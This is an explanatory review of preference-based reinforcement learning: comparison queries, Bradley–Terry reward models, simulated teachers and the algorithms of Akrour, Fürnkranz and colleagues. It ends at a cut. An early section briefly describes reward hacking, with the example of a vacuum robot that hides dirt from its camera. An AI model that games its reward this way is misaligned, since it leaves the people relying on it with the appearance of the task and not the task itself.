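# Preference-based reinforcement learning since 2012: how learners query people and what they optimise

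## What is preference-based reinforcement learning, and why ask for comparisons?

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, from judgements of which of two behaviours is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a program that assigns a number, called a reward, to each step the agent takes, and the agent learns by trial and error to accumulate reward. Preference-based methods replace the programmed reward with a person's comparisons. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published two early algorithms of this kind in 2011 and 2012. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the approach to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Much the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is now used to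 train language models.

### Rewards, returns and policies

A common test task in the field is teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. At each discrete time step, the robot is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of its joints, and takes an action, such as applying a turning force at each joint. The simulator then computes the next state. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and a trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run.

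In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer would also program a reward for each step, perhaps the robot's forward speed. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Both the policy and the environment involve chance, so one policy can produce many different trajectories. We therefore judge a policy by the average, or expected, return of its trajectories, called the policy return. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase this return.

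### Why rewards are hard to write

Small changes to a reward can produce very different behaviour. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives four reasons why a good reward is hard to write.

The best-known problem with hand-written reward functions is reward hacking, where the agent collects the reward without doing the task. For example, a robotic vacuum cleaner that earns points when its camera detects no dirt could learn to cover the dirt up.

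Reward shaping is a more mundane problem and probably takes designers more time. If the walking robot received a reward only at the far end of a track, it would flail for a very long time before getting one, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, such as one for staying upright. These extra rewards have to guide the robot without changing what counts as success. Christiano and colleagues encountered this difficulty with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Its programmed reward already included a bonus for staying upright, yet the robot learned better from people told to prefer clips in which it was upright. The human result comes from a single training run, so it illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of its size.

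A designer may also want to rule out some outcomes entirely, such as the patient's death in a simulated cancer treatment task that Wirth and colleagues cite. An infinite penalty breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick a finite penalty for death, which determines how much risk of death is acceptable in exchange for better results elsewhere. Designers face a milder version of this problem in ordinary trade-offs, such as how much speed a walking robot should give up to save energy or move more smoothly. They rarely know the right weights in advance, so they try a set, train the robot, watch it walk, and decide whether it looks better than it did with the previous set.

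That last judgement is a comparison of two behaviours. Preference-based methods use such comparisons as the training signal, so the designer doesn't have to guess the weights.

### Demonstrations, scores and comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning also avoids a hand-written reward. An expert demonstrates the task, and the algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain what the expert did. It assumes the expert was maximising some reward. This works when someone can perform the task. Christiano and colleagues point to robots with many joints and bodies quite unlike ours. Hardly anyone could make such a robot walk well by controlling it manually, but most people can watch two clips and say which walk is better. Christiano's team used such comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

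A second limitation, according to Wirth and colleagues, is that a learner using inverse reinforcement learning cannot improve on the demonstrations, because every trajectory comes from the expert and the learner gets no feedback on new ones. Later methods do outperform the demonstrator by extrapolating beyond the best of a set of ranked demonstrations, but that ranking is itself a set of comparisons.

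Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for robot movement. To test whether comparisons are also better for training when human inconsistency is not a factor, they had a program supply either the exact total reward of a clip or only the winner of a pair. On the robot tasks, learning to predict the winner worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varies so widely that predicting the totals is a hard regression problem. On Atari games, where they reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

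White, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue for ratings over comparisons in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A comparison, they object, yields only one bit, doesn't show how much better the preferred clip was, and gives a person no way to report that both options are bad. Their method shows one clip at a time and asks for a rating on a short scale. With simulated feedback, it beat a comparison-based baseline on a walking task when the scale had five or six levels. On a four-legged robot, it won with two or three levels, and finer scales made it worse. They also report an advantage with real people, who found rating less demanding and less frustrating than comparing.

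The simulated experiments are weaker evidence than they appear, because a program that rates clips from a known reward keeps the same standards throughout, while human scores are usually criticised for drifting. Wirth and colleagues noted that a finer scale carries more information in principle, but that it is unclear whether people can provide that information reliably. White and colleagues' trials with real people are direct evidence on this question, and they make it hard to claim that comparisons are always easier for people to answer.

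What people compare also matters. Wirth and colleagues distinguish preferences between two actions in the same state, between two states, and between two trajectories. To choose between two joint movements at a given instant, a person has to foresee where each will lead, whereas he can judge two whole walks just by watching them. But the algorithm must then work out which of the hundreds of actions in the better walk made it better, which researchers call the temporal credit assignment problem. A common compromise since 2017 is to show segments, short stretches of a trajectory that the person watches as clips of a second or two.

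### The loop, and two choices within it

Whoever answers the questions is the teacher, and a query is one question to the teacher. Training then goes round in a loop:

1. The robot runs its current policy, and the program stores the trajectories.
2. The program picks a query, usually two trajectories or two segments.
3. The teacher prefers one of them, calls them equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the program discards the query.
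4. The program refits its model of the teacher's preferences to all the answers so far.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm, or some other search method, improves the policy according to the refitted model, and the loop starts again.

At first the robot moves at random, so the teacher can only compare one fall with another. Better questions become possible only as the policy improves, which is one reason to keep asking throughout training. Some methods instead make a single pass over trajectories and preferences collected beforehand. For language models, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the same cycle of data collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation, with comparisons between written answers instead of robot movements.

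The teacher's time is the scarce resource in this loop. A computer can easily simulate the thousands of hours of experience that modern reinforcement learning may need, but no person could sit through them. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Much of the research since 2011 therefore concerns which query to put to the teacher (step 2) and what to fit to the answers (step 4).

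The simplest way to choose which pairs to ask about is to pick them at random. Other methods try to find pairs whose comparison would give the learner more information, such as those where its current predictions are least certain.

Wirth and colleagues sort the methods into three classes by what they learn from the preferences. The first class learns a policy directly, searching for the one that agrees best with the preferences. The second learns a preference relation, a classifier that predicts which of two actions the teacher would favour in a given state, and the policy then takes the action that wins the most pairwise comparisons. The third learns a utility function, a score that explains the preferences, and then searches for a policy that earns a high score.

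Each approach has drawbacks. One way to fit policies directly is to rank them against each other, but this requires new answers for every new pair of policies because old answers cannot be reused. The preference-relation methods in the survey need a finite list of actions, which a walking robot with continuously variable joint forces does not have. A utility function can score a new trajectory without asking the teacher, but the policy may exploit the function's errors. Using a utility function also assumes that a single number can represent the teacher's preferences. This assumption fails if some pairs are truly incomparable, or if the preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

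Most later work took the third approach, learning a utility function. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) updates the classification, covering mainly policies and utility functions and giving preference relations a single sentence. A utility function can score either whole trajectories, like a return, or single steps, like a reward.

### From answers to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

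A utility function produces numbers and the teacher produces choices, so the learner needs an assumption that connects them. The usual one is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write U(σ) for the score of a segment σ; in a method that scores single steps, this is the sum of the predicted rewards within the segment, its partial return. The chance that the teacher prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

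$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{U(\sigma^1)}}{e^{U(\sigma^1)} + e^{U(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(\sigma^1) - U(\sigma^2))}}$$

Suppose the scores are 2 and 1. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 73% chance that the teacher prefers the first. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

To fit the scores, the learner minimises the cross-entropy loss over all the answers collected so far:

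$$L = -\sum \left[ \mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \right]$$

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the teacher chose the first segment, the values are reversed if he chose the second, and both are one half for a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the teacher agrees with the prediction and 1.31 if he does not. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the score difference equals the gap between the answer and the predicted probability. This gap is 0.27 for the expected answer and 0.73 for the surprising one, so a surprising answer changes the scores more.

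The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so the answers don't determine the zero point of the scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that one has to impose a normalisation or read the learned scores only as a ranking. Christiano and colleagues shift and rescale the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread. The choice of zero point is harmless when all runs have the same length, but it matters if the robot's run ends when it falls. Adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length, but a positive constant rewards the robot for staying on its feet and a negative one rewards it for falling over at once. Christiano and colleagues removed such early endings from their tasks for the related reason that an ending reveals information about the goal.

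The model also predicts that people often make mistakes when two segments have similar scores and almost never when the scores are far apart. At a score difference of 10, the teacher should pick the worse segment about once in 22,000 queries. But real people misclick and look away at some steady rate, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, so the predicted chance of a wrong answer never drops below 5%.

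The formula is crude, but it still appears unchanged in *RENEW* (2026), which fits a learned simulator of the environment, instead of a reward, to people's preferences.

### Simulated teachers

In most experiments, a program answers the learner's queries in place of a person. The experimenter takes a task that already has a programmed reward and hides that reward from the learner. The program uses the reward to answer each query, preferring the segment with the higher partial return. Wirth and colleagues found this practice in nearly all the early work outside a few applications, and *PrefCLM* (2024) still describes it as the practice in most existing studies.

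Researchers use simulated teachers partly because a program answers immediately and as often as needed, and partly because it makes the trained agent easier to evaluate. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods, that nobody has access to a real person's reward function, so researchers can't score an agent against it. With a simulated teacher, they can score the agent on the reward function hidden from it and report how close it came to ordinary reinforcement learning with direct access to that reward.

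A simulated teacher that never errs makes learning easier, however. Lee and colleagues built six versions. One is perfect, and each of the others departs from it in one way: it answers at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, flips one answer in ten, gives extra weight to the end of the segment, declares near-equal segments tied, or skips pairs in which both segments are poor. Two leading algorithms of the time did fairly well when the answers were correct but often did poorly when some were wrong. Ties and skipped queries did not hurt performance in this way, and they helped on the hardest walking task. Adding errors to simulated answers has since become a common precaution. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for example, corrupts 16% of the answers in one condition and 28% in another.

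Randomly flipping some simulated answers is still a crude model of how people answer. The hidden reward may include terms that a viewer can't see. Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty for large joint forces from their robot tasks for this reason. In their experiments, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task, except on Ant, where human answers were more useful.

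More recent comparisons also show a modest average gap between simulated and human teachers, but its size varies between datasets. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the mean score across locomotion and manipulation tasks was 78.6 with a simulated teacher and 75.5 with human ones, but on one walking dataset the scores were 108.1 and 90.8. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues collected answers from a crowd on three simulated tasks (standing, walking and running). They concluded that simulated answers are a good substitute for human ones only in some circumstances. They also found that the two kinds of teacher could disagree on many queries and still produce policies that performed about equally well.

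## How did Akrour and colleagues learn from a few dozen comparisons?

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag developed their first two algorithms for swarm robotics, where many small, cheap robots carry out a task together. The designer of a swarm knows what the group should do, but usually not what each robot should do to bring it about. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), they compare this to designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony gets a given task done, when nobody knows how to write a reward for the single ant.

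Demonstrations don't help much either, because a person can hardly steer one robot the way a member of the swarm would. The computation needed to simulate a swarm grows faster than the number of robots, and the simulation may match the real machines poorly because manufacturing tolerances make cheap robots differ from one another. Akrour and his colleagues therefore turned to comparisons, and wanted to train a robot with a few dozen to a couple of hundred of them.

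### Describing what the robot does

The robot's policy was a small neural network with 121 adjustable parameters. It turned the readings of eight infra-red sensors into commands for two motors. The teacher only cares about the robot's behaviour, and two policies with almost the same parameters can behave quite differently. A tiny change in one parameter can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle, which changes everything that follows. This makes it hard to learn the teacher's preferences directly as a function of the parameters.

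Akrour and colleagues therefore described each policy in two ways. They used its parameters to run the robot and search for new policies, and a description of its behaviour to learn what the teacher liked. To build the second description, the robot recorded all its sensor and motor values at every time step, and the program sorted these records into clusters as they arrived. A record started a new cluster if it differed from every existing cluster by more than a set threshold in at least one value. One cluster might contain the moments when the robot drove straight ahead with nothing nearby, and another the moments when it turned with a wall on its left.

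The program then describes a trajectory by the share of time the robot spent in each cluster. With two clusters, a robot that spent 60% of its time in the first would have the description (0.6, 0.4). The experiments produced up to 1,000 clusters. Nobody has to specify what matters in the task, and when a new cluster appears, older trajectories get a zero for it. The description discards the order of events. It also becomes unwieldy for finer distinctions, because the number of clusters grows exponentially as the threshold shrinks.

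### Fitting a utility to the teacher's rankings

The utility of a trajectory is a weighted sum of these time shares. If u is the list of shares and w is a list with one weight per cluster, then

$$J(u) = \langle w, u \rangle = w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2 + \dots$$

A positive weight means that time spent in that cluster raises the score. To find the weights, Akrour and colleagues used a ranking support vector machine, a standard method for learning from ordered pairs. It solves the following problem:

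$$\text{minimise}\quad F(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to}\quad \langle w, u_i^{\text{better}} \rangle - \langle w, u_i^{\text{worse}} \rangle \ge 1 - \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0$$

In each pair, the preferred trajectory has to score at least 1 point more than the other, and any shortfall ξ adds a penalty of C per point. Without the first term, multiplying all the weights by a large enough number would satisfy this constraint for every pair they already ranked correctly. Keeping the weights small makes the method choose the direction that separates the better trajectories from the worse ones most clearly. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this method does not assign a probability to each answer.

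The weights can rise and fall during training. Time in open space may get a high weight early on, when most policies leave the robot stuck against a wall, and a lower weight later, when every policy the teacher sees can cross the open space.

The program finds the next policy to show the teacher by randomly changing the parameters of the best policy so far, running seven variants, and keeping the best one. In one task it did this ten times between questions, so the robot tried about 70 policies on its own for each one the teacher watched. This saves the teacher time but requires a lot of running time on the robot.

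The utility function alone would guide this search poorly, because clusters the robot has never visited have a weight of zero. Akrour and colleagues therefore added a diversity bonus, which measures how much the clusters visited by a new policy differ from those visited by the most similar policy the teacher has already seen. The bonus counts for more after each success and gradually less after a series of failures.

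Akrour and colleagues tested the method in simulation, with a simulated teacher, and averaged the results over 41 runs. In one task, a robot had to cross a maze, which was hard because all places far from a wall look alike to its short-range sensors. The robot reached the end after the teacher had seen 39 policies on average. The same evolutionary search without a learned utility function had to show the teacher every policy it tried, and it needed 140. In a second task, two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, and the learned utility function made the search about ten times faster.

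The gain in the maze disappeared when Akrour and colleagues fitted the utility to the network's parameters instead of the time shares. A search that pursued only diversity also did poorly in the maze, although on a grid of 16 squares it found the best policy in about 20 steps, against 30 for their method. They also proved that their method converges, but only for an artificial problem in which an agent on a line of states has to learn to keep going right.

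### The expected utility of selection

The diversity bonus rewards any difference, including those no teacher would plausibly like. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) replaced it in *APRIL* (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning) with a criterion that accounts for what the teacher might want. In each round, the teacher watches one new trajectory and says whether it is better than the best one so far.

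In APRIL, a few answers cannot determine hundreds of weights. Suppose there are two clusters and the teacher prefers (0.7, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.6). Any weights with w₁ greater than w₂ agree with that answer. The version space is the set of all weight vectors that agree with the answers so far, and each new answer removes part of it.

The criterion for choosing the next trajectory is its expected utility of selection. Write u for the candidate, u* for the best trajectory so far, and W for the version space. Then

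$$\text{EUS}(u) = \mathbb{E}_{w \in W}\left[\max\left(\langle w, u \rangle, \langle w, u^* \rangle\right)\right]$$

For every weight vector that might be the teacher's, we work out which of the two trajectories he would pick and how much he would value it, then average those values. The formula takes the maximum because the robot still has u* if the teacher rejects the candidate.

For example, suppose that only two weight vectors remain, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that they are equally likely. In other words, the teacher cares only about time in the first cluster or only about time in the second. The best trajectory so far is (0.5, 0.5), which is worth 0.5 in either case. The robot could show one of two candidates:

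| Candidate | Utility if w = (1, 0) | Utility if w = (0, 1) | Expected utility | Expected utility of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | (0.6 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.55 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75 |

The candidates have the same expected utility, so a learner that used only that criterion would rank them equally. So would a learner that only tried to halve the version space, because for each candidate one weight vector ranks it above the current best and the other ranks it below. The expected utility of selection is highest for (1, 0), because the teacher might like it much more than the current best, and if he doesn't, the robot keeps the current best.

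Akrour and colleagues took the criterion from research on recommender systems. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) studied programs that show a customer several products and ask which she likes best. Such a program seems to face a conflict between showing products she probably wants now and showing products whose comparison would reveal more about her taste, even if she would buy none of them. The expected utility of selection measures how well a set pleases her now. Viappiani and Boutilier measured how useful the same set is as a question by its expected posterior utility, which is the expected utility of the best product in the whole catalogue once the program knows her answer.

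They proved that if the customer makes no mistakes, the set that is best by the first measure is also best by the second. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) sketch the argument in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*. They replace each product in any given set with the one the program would recommend if the customer picked it. The new set's value as a recommendation is at least as high as the old set's value as a question. A set's value as a question is also never lower than its value as a recommendation, because the program can always recommend whatever the customer picked. The highest value is therefore the same on both measures.

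This result saves a lot of computation because the program doesn't have to search the whole catalogue again for each possible answer. With 506 products, an exact search for the best set took two days using the expected utility of selection and two weeks using the expected posterior utility. Approximate methods for the easier problem took a second or less.

However, the theorem applies only to the best set, and the two measures can rank other questions differently. In the example above, the teacher's answer fully reveals his weights whichever candidate the robot shows. If the robot can produce both (1, 0) and (0, 1), it can then give him a trajectory worth 1 after either question, so both questions have the same expected posterior utility. The candidate (1, 0) has a higher expected utility of selection only because its benefit is immediate. The best question would compare (1, 0) with (0, 1),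 which scores 1 on both measures.

That question would never come up in APRIL, because one of the two trajectories it shows is always the best so far. This halves what the teacher has to watch, but the question is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2013) defend this choice in *Interactive Robot Education* with another result from Viappiani and Boutilier. When answers contain no errors, a pair made up of the option with the highest expected utility and the best partner for it achieves at least 75% of the highest possible expected posterior utility. The best trajectory so far is not always that option, but it should usually be close.

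### Making the criterion computable

With hundreds of clusters, the version space has hundreds of dimensions, and averaging over it exactly is infeasible. Akrour and colleagues split it into the weight vectors that favour the candidate and those that favour the current best. To compute the expected utility of selection, they need the average weight vector of each part and the probability that the teacher's weights lie in it. They approximate both quantities with the support vector machine.

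To approximate the averages, they add the imagined answer to the list of real ones and solve the ranking problem again. Adding "the teacher prefers the candidate" gives a solution w⁺, and adding the opposite answer gives w⁻. Each solution is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside its part of the version space, and they use this centre in place of the true centre of mass.

For the probabilities, they use the inverse of F, the quantity that the support vector machine minimises. If the imagined answer fits badly with the earlier ones, only a narrow range of weights can satisfy them all. The solution then needs large weights, F is high, and 1/F is low. The resulting approximation is

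$$\text{AEUS}(u) = \frac{1}{F(w^+)} \langle w^+, u \rangle + \frac{1}{F(w^-)} \langle w^-, u^* \rangle$$

One round of APRIL then goes as follows:

1. The program proposes new parameters for the policy, and the robot runs it to produce one or more trajectories.
2. For each trajectory, the program solves the ranking problem twice, once for each answer the teacher might give.
3. It computes the approximate criterion for each trajectory and averages the results to get a score for the policy.
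4. After trying many policies, it picks the one with the highest score, and the robot demonstrates it.
5. The teacher says whether the demonstration is better than the best one so far, and the program adds the answer to its list.

The quantities 1/F are not true probabilities, since they don't have to add up to 1. We can apply the formula to the two candidates from the example, before the teacher has given any answers. For (1, 0), the solutions are w⁺ = (1, −1) and w⁻ = (−1, 1), F is 1 for both, and the criterion is 1. For (0.6, 0.4), the two trajectories are so similar that the weights have to grow to (5, −5) to separate them by one point, so F rises to 25 and the criterion falls to 0.04. The candidates rank the same as before, but the exact values were 0.75 and 0.55, so the approximation penalises small changes much more heavily. Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that it also lacks the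 optimality guarantees of the original.

They tested the approximation on an artificial problem with 10, 20, 50 and 100 dimensions. In each of 101 runs, they drew a hidden weight vector at random and generated 1,000 random points to stand for trajectories. The program repeatedly chose a point, and a simulated teacher compared it with the best one so far. The approximate criterion did about as well as an estimate of the exact one that took more computation, using 10,000 sampled weight vectors. The approximate criterion's performance declined gradually as the number of dimensions grew, and choosing points at random caught up. This is a concern because the robot in the maze could have several hundred clusters.

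### Mountain car and cancer treatment

Akrour and colleagues then tried APRIL on two standard problems with simulated teachers, again averaging over 101 runs. In the mountain car problem, the agent must drive a car from a valley to the top of a hill. The teacher preferred the trajectory that reached the top sooner or, if neither reached it within 1,000 time steps, the one that came closer. In the cancer treatment problem, the agent chooses the dose of a drug for a simulated patient over twelve months. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but makes the treatment more toxic. The teacher preferred the trajectory with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end. The policies were neural networks with 37 parameters for the car and 397 for the treatment.

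The main comparison was with inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert's trajectory and found the best policy after about seven iterations on the mountain car and two on the cancer problem. APRIL started without an expert trajectory and received only one bit of information per demonstration, but it caught up after about 15 comparisons on both problems. Akrour and colleagues also tested CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary search method that doesn't learn a model of the teacher. CMA-ES remained well behind over the same number of demonstrations, and on the cancer problem it did even worse when they added random noise to the patient's response.

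Fifteen yes-or-no answers are very few for training a network with 397 parameters. The time shares explain much of this, since the program only has to learn which clusters are good, and the robot can search for suitable parameters without asking anyone. It is harder to tell how much the new query criterion contributed, because Akrour and colleagues did not test the 2011 method with its diversity bonus on these problems, or a version of APRIL that chose its demonstrations at random. Only the artificial test compares ways of choosing the question while keeping everything else the same.

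Both problems are also small, with two numbers describing the state and one action to choose at each step. The teacher judges each trajectory as a whole, up to 1,000 steps in the mountain car, so APRIL still has the temporal credit assignment problem. Akrour and colleagues suggested learning preferences over fragments as future work.

The simulated teacher also never made a mistake. Akrour and colleagues knew that real preferences would be noisy, but argued that with far fewer answers than clusters, some weight vector would nearly always agree with every answer. That keeps the version space from becoming empty, but a wrong answer still removes the teacher's true weights from it, and the learner then chooses later questions based on the weights that remain.

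### Allowing for a fallible teacher

Akrour and Sebag addressed this problem with Schoenauer and a fourth author, Jean-Christophe Souplet. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, assume that a teacher errs only when two trajectories are close in utility. Let z be the true difference in utility between the first trajectory and the second, and let δ be a threshold. If the difference is larger than δ in either direction, the teacher always answers correctly. Below the threshold, the chance that he prefers the first trajectory is

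$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2\delta}$$

so it rises in a straight line from 0 at z = −δ, through one half when the trajectories are equally good, to 1 at z = δ.

The program doesn't know δ. It assumes that δ can be anything between 0 and an upper limit M, with equal probability, and that it can change from one answer to the next. With a single fixed threshold, one unusually large mistake could keep the program from ever identifying the teacher's utility function. A changing threshold also allows for teachers who change their minds, or for several teachers taking turns. Averaging over δ gives

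$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2M}\left(1 + \ln\frac{M}{|z|}\right) \quad \text{for } |z| < M$$

The teacher answers correctly about 92% of the time when the difference is half of M, and about 67% of the time when it is a tenth of M.

These probabilities replace the hard cuts of the version space. An answer that conflicts with a weight vector now lowers that vector's probability instead of eliminating the vector, unless the answer would require a mistake larger than M. If M is too small, a random error on an obvious pair, of the kind Christiano and colleagues later allowed for, would permanently rule out the teacher's true weights.

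Errors also reduce the expected utility of selection, because the teacher sometimes picks the worse trajectory. Akrour and colleagues proved that the reduction is at most about M/19.6. The expected loss is the difference in utility between the two trajectories multiplied by the probability of an error. Errors are frequent when the trajectories are nearly equal, but each one then loses very little utility. As the difference grows, errors become rarer and eventually stop. The expected loss is largest at a difference of about 0.28M, where the teacher errs 18% of the time and the loss is 0.28M × 0.18, or about M/19.6.

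Because this loss is small, the program can choose its questions as if the teacher were infallible, which is much easier to compute. It still allows for mistakes when it updates its beliefs after each answer. To find the next policy, it alternates between guessing the weights and improving the policy:

1. It draws a weight vector at random according to the current probabilities, and finds a policy that does well under it.
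2. It collects all the weight vectors under which this policy beats the best demonstration so far, and computes their average.
3. It finds a policy that does well under this average, and returns to step 2 until the policy stops improving.

The expected utility of selection never falls from one pass to the next. For the weight vectors collected in step 2, the new policy is at least as good on average as the previous one, and for all other weight vectors the best demonstration so far is still available. The search can get stuck at a local optimum, so the program restarts it from ten different draws and keeps the best result.

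### Results with mistakes, simulated and real

The clearest evidence about real mistakes comes from *Interactive Robot Education*, which used an earlier version of this method. The authors themselves trained an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to drive up to another robot. After each demonstration, the teacher touched the robot's front sensors if it had done better than before, or its back sensors if it had done worse. In all five runs, the robot reached its target after five answers. In one run, the teacher's third answer mistakenly favoured a trajectory that spent much less time at the target. The program then gave its highest weight to having nothing in view, and the robot went astray, but it recovered after one more answer.

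In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues used a simulated teacher to study the teacher's mistakes more systematically. An agent had to find its way around a grid of 25 squares. The researchers varied both the limit M that governed the teacher's actual mistakes and the limit the program assumed. The agent learned the task after about 30 answers, and faster when the teacher was more reliable.

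The assumed limit also affected how often the teacher made mistakes. When the program assumed a less reliable teacher than it had, it learned less from each answer, so it showed poor trajectories for longer. The teacher then made more errors, because poor trajectories are hard to tell apart. Akrour and colleagues concluded on their conference poster that the program should trust the teacher only to a limited extent, but that too little trust leads to more errors. The experiment supports only the second point. The assumed limit was never lower than the true one, so the experiment did not test how much harm too much trust would do.

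The other results came from control problems and a humanoid robot:

| Task | Answers needed | How Akrour and colleagues set it up |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 | Nine hand-made features; simulated teacher |
| Riding a bicycle | 15 | Network with 210 parameters; simulated teacher with some errors |
| Nao robot, 13 states | 10 | Target at least 5 actions away |
| Nao robot, 20 states | 24 | Target at least 10 actions away |

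The Nao, a 58 cm tall robot, had to reach a given posture, such as raising a hand, by choosing among three actions. The results are averages over only five runs, but they show that the method could train a physical robot in minutes.

For the pole and the bicycle, Akrour and colleagues compare their query counts with those of a rival method published in 2012 by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, which needed about 15 and 20 queries. This comparison overstates the advantage of *Programming by Feedback*, because the rival method showed the teacher short clips. The demonstrations in *Programming by Feedback* lasted 3,000 time steps for the pole and up to 30,000 for the bicycle, so fewer queries did not necessarily mean less watching.

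The low numbers also depend on information the program had before the first question. For the pole, it had used 33,000 random trials to estimate how the cart responds to each action. One of the nine features was centred on the balanced position, so the program mainly had to learn to give that feature the highest weight. Akrour and colleagues also defined the e-puck's 16 states by hand, as combinations of distance and direction to the target, whereas the 2011 method had built its own clusters from raw sensor readings.

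On the harder bicycle task, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed to produce a decent policy from the learned utility function, although the same algorithm had worked for the pole. Akrour and colleagues had to use CMA-ES instead, which tries out complete policies and compares their scores.

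## What did the other early methods learn, and how did they ask?

Akrour and colleagues used the teacher's answers to fit a score for whole trajectories. Between 2011 and 2016, other researchers fitted a ranking of actions, a probability distribution over policies or a score for single steps, and one group compared policies directly. This choice affects which questions the teacher has to answer and whether old answers remain useful after the policy changes.

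### Ranking the actions in a state

Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011) developed the method in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* at the same time as Akrour's first algorithm and independently of it. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) then gave the method a formal framework. The paper gives an example of natural feedback from chess, where a commentator can mark one move as a blunder and recommend another without saying how much better it is.

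The method modifies an existing technique called approximate policy iteration. In the original, the program samples states and tries every action in each one, following the current policy to the end after that first action. It repeats these simulated runs, called rollouts, many times to average out chance. If one action is significantly better than all the others, the program records it as the right choice for that state. A classifier trained on these records becomes the next policy, and the process starts again.

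Fürnkranz and colleagues objected that this wastes most of the rollouts. If two actions are equally good and a third is much worse, the original technique learns nothing from that state because it has no single winner. Their version records every pair of actions that differ significantly, even if both are mediocre. It then trains a separate classifier for each pair. Write f_ij(s) for the classifier's vote, between 0 and 1, for action i over action j in state s. Action j gets the rest of the vote, and the policy takes the action with the highest total:

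$$F(a_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} f_{ij}(s), \qquad f_{ji}(s) = 1 - f_{ij}(s)$$

Suppose a cart balancing a pole can push left, push right or do nothing. The classifiers give "left" 0.9 against "nothing" and 0.6 against "right", and "nothing" 0.3 against "right". The other action in each pair gets the remainder of 1. The totals are 1.5 for left, 1.1 for right and 0.4 for nothing, so the cart pushes left.

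These comparisons largely avoid the temporal credit assignment problem. Both rollouts start in the same state and follow the same policy after the first step, so a consistent difference between them must come from the first action. However, the method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

The first experiments used the pole and the mountain car, and applied a statistical test to numerical rewards to decide which action was better. With nine possible forces on the cart, the original technique could learn something from 27% of the sampled states, and the new one from 78%. As the number of actions rose from 3 to 17, the original technique's highest success rate fell, while the new one's stayed about the same. Fürnkranz and colleagues also tested a version that had the same pairwise classifiers as the new technique but used only comparisons involving the best action. It also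 did worse than the new technique, so the gain came from the extra comparisons.

The second experiment, on simulated cancer treatment, used no numerical reward. A standard reward for this task required four thresholds and eight scores, and its designers valued a patient's death at −60. Akrour's simulated teacher had avoided most of these numbers but still added tumour size to toxicity, which assumes a fixed rate of exchange between them. Fürnkranz and colleagues preferred one treatment to another if only its patient survived. If both patients survived, they preferred a treatment that was at least as good on both final tumour size and highest toxicity. If each treatment was better on one measure, or if both patients died, they left the pair unranked.

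The program chose among four doses each month. On 200 new virtual patients, the learned policy had a lower death rate than random dosing or any constant dose.

A doctor could not easily replace the program that made these comparisons. The program compared ten pairs of rollouts for each pair of doses, and four doses make six pairs, so a single state took 60 comparisons. The method also discards its comparisons each time the policy changes, because a comparison shows which action is better if the old policy chooses the later actions, and that may not hold under the new policy.

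### Keeping a distribution over policies

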